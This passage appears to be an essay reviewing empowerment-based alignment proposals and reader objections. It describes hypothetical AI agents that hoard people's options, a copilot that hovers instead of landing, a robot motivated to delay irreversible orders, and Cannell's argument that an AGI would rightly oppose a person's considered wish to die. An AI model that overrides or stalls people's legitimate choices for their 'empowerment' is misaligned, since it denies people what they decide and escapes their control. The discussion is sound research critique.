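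Another reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined forcing a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would make an enormous difference, but she could not use them to bring about anything she wanted. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better. It assigns her little power, because she cannot work out which actions lead to which outcomes and so has little chance of attaining any particular goal.

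Charlie Steiner's complaint about unspent resources is harder to answer. People usually use up options when they get what they want. Someone who buys a house can no longer buy anything else with the money. An agent that wanted the buyer to have as many options as possible would want them never to spend the money. The copilot that hovered did something similar, since a craft in the air can still land in many places.

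Part of the answer is that a person does not have an option if she will always be stopped from using it. If the copilot always prevents a landing, the player cannot land even if she chooses to. Heitzig and Potham therefore include the robot's own behaviour when they calculate what people can attain. They argue that the robot will eventually obey an irreversible order, because otherwise the person would never have had that choice. However, in their worked example the robot cares only about the present and has committed itself to obeying a confirmed order. A robot that cared about the future would still lose something each time a person used up an option, so it would have a motive to delay.

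Cannell grants that an agent concerned only with people's long-term power would always put that power ahead of short-term pleasure. He proposes that an AGI learn people's values and follow them in the short term, but rely on empowerment for the long term. He expects short-term values to be easier to learn, because errors in a model of someone's values build up as those values change. He also thinks *Lunar Lander* is too short a game to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing, an agent that looked far enough ahead would land.

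This works for the pilot because landing gives her more options later. It does not help an old man who wants to spend his savings on one last journey, since nothing he can do afterwards will replace the money. The commenter JenniferRM raised a more extreme case, in which someone decides after 500 years of a full life that she wants to die. Cannell expects an AGI devoted only to her empowerment to oppose her decision, and thinks it would be right to do so. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and who would earlier have wanted someone to prevent his suicide. But this does not show that it would be right to oppose a considered decision that has no such cause, and another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia.

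If the AGI learned the old man's values, it could help him book the journey because he wants to go, even though staying at home would leave him more options. It would need to know when his wishes should take priority over his future power. One reader doubted that any fixed time horizon would work, because an agent with a short one ignores the future and an agent with a long one hoards. The old man's journey is a short-term plan, but it may matter more to him than anything he could do with the money later.

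Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the robot starts with equal weights on all possible goals and changes them as it learns what a person wants. At first, it would keep the old man's savings available for journeys he will never take. As it learned more, it would give less weight to those journeys and more to the one he has planned. If it became certain of one goal, it would just help him achieve it.
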